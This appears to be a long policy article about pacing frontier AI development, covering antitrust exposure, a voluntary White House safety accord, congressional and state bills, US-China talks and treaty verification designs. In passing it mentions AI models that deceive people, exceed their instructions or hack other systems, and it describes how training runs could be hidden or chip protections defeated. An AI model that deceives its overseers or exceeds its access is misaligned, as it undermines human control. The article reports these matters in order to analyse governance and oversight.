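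Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. It contains no leaked documents and does not call the safety concerns fake. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent.

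Good intentions may offer AI labs little defence under antitrust law if they agree to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. The Justice Department also treated slower innovation as a harm in 1969, when it accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial.

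The consumers suing the companies still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may slow down for similar reasons without agreeing to, and public statements that pacing is a good idea are not a contract. Lehane's remark is more damaging, but the companies could have been working on shared safety tests, which are much easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. The consumers would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, which is difficult because models kept improving.

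Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because lawyers will advise executives not to discuss the pace of development with competitors. The complaint stresses that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. A law that put a treaty into effect would solve this problem by providing the missing legal authority. The government could also supervise the discussions, as it did in 2020 when it gave competing medical suppliers antitrust protection so that they could coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

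Hanley and Rao distrust any such exemption. In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the companies' request for one a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption lets the companies set the limits in private, but much less so if a public agency sets the limits and the companies only have to obey them.

### Is it regulatory capture?

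Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose strictest requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no interest in harming them. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it does not settle whether rules might protect Anthropic from its larger competitors.

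That version of the charge became more plausible in 2026 because Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. If every lab improved its models at half speed, a competitor three months behind would need about six months to reach the leader's present position. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

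Amodei's later proposals are harder to explain as self-protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that US states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei here but objects that Anthropic pushes its competitors to go faster by racing to build superintelligence itself.

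A selfish motive would not make the rules bad, and it could even help a treaty. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they would have lost trade without it, and their support lasted through a difficult Senate vote. But a lab that supports a limit only because it is ahead might change its mind once a competitor overtakes it.

### What six companies signed

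On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Altman told a television interviewer the next day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

Shelving a finished model is costly, so it is better evidence of restraint than publishing an essay. But a company also has commercial reasons to shelve a model that habitually deceives people or exceeds its instructions, because such a model is a bad product and could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A treaty might require a company to hold back a well-behaved model only because it was too capable, which would be much harder.

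On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six companies at the White House. They were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes their four promises. Each company would:

1. "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
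2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls;
4. have an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

None of these promises limits how fast a company may improve its models. They are also less specific about access than Amodei's essay, since an outside auditor may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

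The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Other laws might still punish a company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor, but a company that openly abandoned the accord would risk only its reputation.

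The companies may have promised so little in the accord partly because of the antitrust suit. Each company promised to control its own models and choose its own auditor, so none had to agree on anything with a competitor. The president also opposed doing more. Rugaber and colleagues report that earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI.

A White House task force took over the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

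On 3 December the task force and the companies added deadlines to their accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

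The dates make some failures easy to spot, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed accounting standards and can lose their licences, whereas AI auditing has few standards and little licensing so far.

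### Who could halt a model?

In mid-September Congress was far from passing a law on AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. Johnson said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. He did not explain how a company could slow down alone without losing its lead.

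Several bills had supporters from both parties. They differ most in what the government could do about a dangerous model:

| Sponsors | Main requirement | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks | Mainly disclosure, with the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced models | The 2025 version bars the release of models whose developers refuse to take part |
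| Lieu and Moran | Powerful models have a "kill switch" | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |

The bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it the support of some safety campaigners. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill has the clearest penalty. Its 2025 version would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the tests. That would hurt a start-up, but a company that made $10 billion from the model could pay the minimum fine for 27 years.

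Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill comes closest to what a treaty would need, because it would let an official order a model shut down. A shutdown order works best on models that run on the developer's own servers. It would not stop copies of open weights from running on other people's computers, and it would come after the training that a treaty would try to prevent.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further than these bills by proposing to regulate development itself. Besides risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, he wants the law to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and to pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it has taken other first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

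U.S. states have moved faster than Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The legislature had approved limits of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

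These fines are probably large enough to make a company file its reports, since filing costs little, but they could not enforce a limit on training. If a forbidden model were worth $10 billion, a $3 million fine would be more than 3,000 times too small to deter the company, even if the state were certain to catch it.

State AI laws also depend on federal tolerance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on enforcing them, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison seems to fit the states less well, since they passed their laws before most of the labs were asking for any.

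### Could Washington deliver its labs?

If the United States signed a treaty limiting AI training, the government would know roughly where to inspect, because a handful of companies do the training in data centres that are hard to hide. Two of those companies have promised to let evaluators in. The government would be much less sure of learning what happened inside the companies. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its own employees' security warnings months before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator in the building might have passed such warnings on, but a voluntary auditor who reports to the company's board might not have.

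The government would have almost no penalty to impose, though it could cancel contracts, delay the release of models or threaten a company as it threatened Anthropic. Such pressure worked quickly when the NSA wanted a pause in cryptography research, but that pause cost the companies little. A company with a model worth billions would have good reason to resist, and the courts might side with it.

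American AI developers would probably not benefit from leaving the United States, at least at first. Their largest data centres, most of their staff and many of their customers are there, and they need American export licences to take advanced chips to much of the world. Trump suggested in September that local opposition to data centres could force companies "to go overseas", which would slowly weaken the government's leverage over them. A law that covered American companies wherever they trained their models would help to preserve that leverage.

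Enforcement is politically easier than it was in 2025. Several of the companies that would have to obey a limit now say they want one, and 55 per cent of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good. But large donors, Nvidia's lobbying and the economy's heavy dependence on AI investment make enforcement harder. Martin cites a projection that this investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027.

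The government's interest in restraint has changed much less. Asked about cooperation with China on the day of the accord, Trump said "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". Coolidge was similarly unwilling to give up much for a naval treaty in 1927, and a few determined opponents were enough to block it. The labs can make a limit easier for a president to enforce, but he would still have to think that the danger of racing outweighed the advantage of being ahead.

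## US-China talks and proposed AI treaties

Trump did not want to limit American AI companies, but he met Xi Jinping three times in 2026, and each time at least one of the two governments announced a modest promise about AI. Researchers outside government have designed much stricter treaties, which would cap training runs and send inspectors into private data centres.

### What the two governments promised

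Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

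In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He made the proposal in Manhattan four days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

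The White House published the results on 25 September in a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week later, a headline still described the system as a proposal (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026).

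On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans contained no commitment to slow development.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, which have yet to be specified. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency's summary, reprinted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer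 China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither promise. It reports Xi saying only that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

In November 2024, by contrast, both governments reported that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions but has less support, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

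| Meeting | Promise about AI | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between governments | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet; both governments confirmed the channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, in an interview |

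The promises appear in fact sheets, official summaries and interviews, not in a signed treaty, and none of them binds a company. The companies have signed the voluntary White House accord, but China is not a party to it.

### An incident channel needs the companies

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might start a war. Each government owned the weapons it would be reporting on, but an AI lab may be the only one that knows its model has attacked someone else's computers. Nothing announced at the US-China summits requires the lab to tell its government. For a hotline between rivals to be useful, labs would have to report such attacks much sooner than the 72 hours allowed in New York or the 15 days usually allowed in California.

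If companies did report quickly, the channel could help a rival tell a company's breach from a government's. In the earlier example with six fairly unruly companies, a breach made the rival 49 per cent confident that the government was cheating. If an honest government would report such a breach 80 per cent of the time, and a cheating one only 10 per cent, the rival's suspicion would fall to 11 per cent after a report, or rise to 81 per cent if it found the breach without a report.

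Wider cooperation will probably take longer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### Three designs for a stronger treaty

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses in total:

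- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train freely.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would therefore have prohibited V3, which came out in 2024. It would have let companies keep running the models they already had and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

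Scher and colleagues also propose gathering chips into monitored sites and barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. In practice, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Sixteen would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²².

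The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A in July 2026. Under the plan, countries would declare their computing power, count their chips and have auditors check their data centres. The plan also includes a five-year pause, which is much longer than any that governments could sustain in Gan's illustrative model.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* (2025) starts from national law. Regulators could require risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on how data centres are used, and tests before release. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national systems. A separate agreement would limit the supply of chips to countries outside the agency. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in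 a joint public-private project. Such a project would make it harder for China to trust a treaty.

### Who could enter a private lab?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so Chinese inspectors might work in a data centre in Texas that trains OpenAI's models, and American inspectors in one of Alibaba's. Of the three arrangements, this is the most intrusive and requires the least trust in the other government.

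Plan A's auditors could compare a data centre with its declaration by counting chips and checking electricity use, without reading a company's code. But a declared data centre can still run a forbidden training job, so somebody would also have to check what the chips were doing.

In Belfield's system, companies would deal mainly with their national regulators, which the international agency would monitor. The UN's aviation agency similarly audits governments' safety oversight rather than inspecting airlines itself. Companies should find this arrangement easier to accept, but a regulator may depend on the company it is supposed to check. The US aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. A rival state would want the agency to be able to visit labs without the regulator's permission.

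A company could also refuse to let inspectors in. The American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty requires officials to get a search warrant if a plant's owner does not consent to an inspection. An AI treaty would probably need a similar procedure, with deadlines short enough that a lab could not delete its records during a legal dispute.

### What happens to a company that cheats or moves

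International inspectors can report a breach, but they cannot fine an American company or imprison its managers. Congress would have to write those penalties into law, whichever design the two governments chose. Scher and colleagues describe enforcement that begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means. These measures suit a defiant country or a rogue developer, but they are much too blunt for a company whose own government is trying to punish it.

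Belfield's licences would give that government a better tool than fines. A fine has to be enormous to outweigh the gain from a forbidden model, whereas a regulator could stop a company from training any more large models by withdrawing its approval. The government might hesitate to do this to a company that banks and hospitals depend on. Suspending only the company's permission to train, while letting it serve existing customers, would be politically easier.

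A company that moved abroad would have to find chips. Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. Belfield's chip agreement works much like the chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Either could make leaving unprofitable if members controlled nearly all the world's supply. Plan A's chip counts could also help, because if a company shipped its chips abroad, its home country's total would come up short.

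These controls would be much weaker without China, because Huawei could supply countries outside the agreement. They would also come too late for chips already in those countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore need rules for third countries from the start, particularly those that already host large American data centres.

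### Who pays for the lost business?

The direct cost of inspection would be small compared with the cost of not training the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped for a trillion-dollar valuation. If half of that value depended on models that a treaty would forbid, the treaty would cost each company's investors $500 billion, and no government is likely to compensate them in full.

The US government might not have to compensate AI companies for the limits a treaty puts on them. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but courts rarely order payment when a regulation merely makes property less valuable. A law that let companies keep selling their current models would probably count as that kind of regulation. If officials confiscated chips, the owners would have a much stronger claim. At the price Scher and colleagues give, buying 100,000 H100s would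 cost about $3.1 billion, which a government could afford. Moving the chips to a monitored site and letting the owners rent them out would cost less.

The benefits that Scher and colleagues suggest offering, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, would go to countries that join and would do little for a shareholder in Anthropic. Under Plan A's five-year pause, a company that had bought chips for training would end up with hardware several generations old, although it could recover some of the cost by serving customers in the meantime. Belfield's public-private project could turn some labs into paid contractors, so taxpayers would bear more of the cost, while his licensing rules alone would leave most of it with the companies.

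Paying researchers might be more useful than paying shareholders. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments and Japan helped fund a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so they would not sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the AI research they want to restrict. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year to work on safety would cost $10 billion a year, the same as the profit from one forbidden model in the earlier examples.

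### Checking companies without trusting their government

A rival state needs evidence of compliance that the company and its government could not fake together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, three based on hardware and three on people. Using several at once makes cheating much harder. For example, if three independent checks each caught a breach half the time, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time.

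Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said. A random sample would be enough. If a company declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 of them, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, because the chance that all 300 would be in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

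Old chips are a bigger problem because there is no complete record of where they are. Smugglers may have taken about 140,000 into China in 2024 alone. If those were all H100s working together, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, roughly 150 times the threshold above which a run would be prohibited. Sampling cannot find undeclared chips, so Scher and colleagues would look for them with supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, power consumption and challenge inspections.

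**Hardware-enabled guarantees** are devices built into or attached to a chip that would check its work and block anything the treaty forbade. A secure processor would store the agreed rules, and a sealed casing would show whether anyone had tampered with it. Inspectors could confirm that the chip was following the rules without seeing the company's model. Both governments would have to examine the design, since Beijing already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls.

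Some of the components needed to verify a treaty already exist. Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed statement that they are running in a protected mode. But in October 2025, researchers with physical access to a server defeated protections of this kind using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A lab that wanted to cheat would have the same access to its own servers, so a treaty could not rely on the current versions of these protections. Chips already in use would also need extra devices or human inspectors.

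A simpler device could monitor the cables between chips. In training, thousands of chips usually exchange large amounts of data, while serving customers requires much less traffic between groups of servers. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between groups. This distinction has become less reliable because models now learn partly from answers they generate themselves, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

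Rival states have already accepted resident inspectors at a private company. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors to live beside Hercules's rocket plant in Utah, while American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. Inspectors at both sites watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but did not move freely through the workshops. The arrangement lasted until 2001.

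Inspectors would have to work inside data centres. From the gates, they could see chips arriving and leaving, but not a training run or a finished model being sent out over a network. Anthropic has begun admitting outside evaluators, whose work may show how much an outsider with good access can notice.

Employees know about work that never appears in a company's declarations, and CoCom learned of the Soviet propeller machines from an insider's letter. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A treaty would have to extend that whistleblower protection to employees who report to a foreign inspectorate, because their reports could otherwise look like theft of trade secrets or even espionage.

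This would probably work much better in the United States than in China, where senior AI staff need permission to travel. Private interviews could help a little, but frightened people have good reason to stay silent. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave its inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. Four months later, shortly before the war, the inspectors were still only planning to request such interviews.

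| Tool | State of the tool in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Work today for very large data centres |
| Chip counts | Feasible for new chips, unreliable for old ones |
| Monitors on cables | Components exist, but no treaty has tested them at a frontier lab |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Mostly designs, with breakable early versions of some parts |
| Resident inspectors | Worked at missile plants, but no rival's inspectors live at an AI lab |
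| Whistleblower protection | Exists in some domestic laws, but depends heavily on the country |

A treaty signed now would therefore have to begin with human inspectors, declarations and intelligence, and add better hardware later. Scher and colleagues plan for this, since they expect chips that can prove their own compliance to reduce the number of intrusive inspections.

### Trade secrets

An inspector who works beside a lab's engineers may learn secrets worth billions to a competitor. The nuclear industry faced this problem when it began enriching uranium in centrifuges, whose design was both a commercial secret and useful for making bombs. In the early 1980s the countries involved agreed to let international inspectors into centrifuge halls at short notice, but only for a limited number of visits and along agreed routes. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and monitor electricity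 use without opening the company's files.

That answer works for a simple cap but less well for the full draft by Scher and colleagues. In runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods and no new algorithms, which seems hard to do without looking at the code. If a rival learned a lab's secrets this way, the lab would lose less while the treaty stopped everyone from using them at scale, but the rival would have an advantage if the treaty collapsed. Inspectors from neutral countries would reduce this danger, though the two governments would have to trust them.

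### Hidden sites

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which about 950 H100s could perform in a month. With their servers and cooling, these chips would use around 1.3 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellites would probably not detect them, so the argument that data centres are too big to hide fails at this limit.

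A training run that could extend the frontier would be much harder to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To do that in a month, a hidden site would need about 475,000 H100 chips, which would use roughly 650 megawatts. A low limit on training compute gives inspectors a margin for error, because a company could secretly exceed it many times over and still be far behind the frontier.

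A company could also spread a training run across many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with computers on three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations. That is about one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, so the method is still far from training a frontier model. But it means inspectors cannot treat each small site separately and need a reliable count of the chips.

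### Progress that needs little compute

A cap on operations becomes weaker as researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in a language model was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had required more than 2 × 10²⁵. The cap would have to fall every year to keep the strongest legal model from becoming more capable.

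Retraining an existing model can be cheaper still. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which reasons step by step, with about $294,000 worth of computing. By the same rough arithmetic, that was about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the limit for a prohibited run. A treaty would have to count the original training too, or set a lower limit for retraining. Even then, people could retrain published models on computers that no inspector knew about.

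This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They argue that governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons before, and that so few people have the necessary skills that interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers could reveal secret work. The American experience is mixed. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on publishing better training methods would affect far more people and would invite the same free speech challenge as the encryption controls.

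Counting researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. A small team with a good model could try ideas that once required a large laboratory, and there might be few employees to interview and none willing to report violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better AI would make their agreement less effective. The best reply is that running thousands of AI systems as researchers would require a lot of chips, so inspectors who monitored how chips were used would have some chance of detecting the work. The declining value of counting researchers is also a reason to start inspections early, while secret research still needs people.
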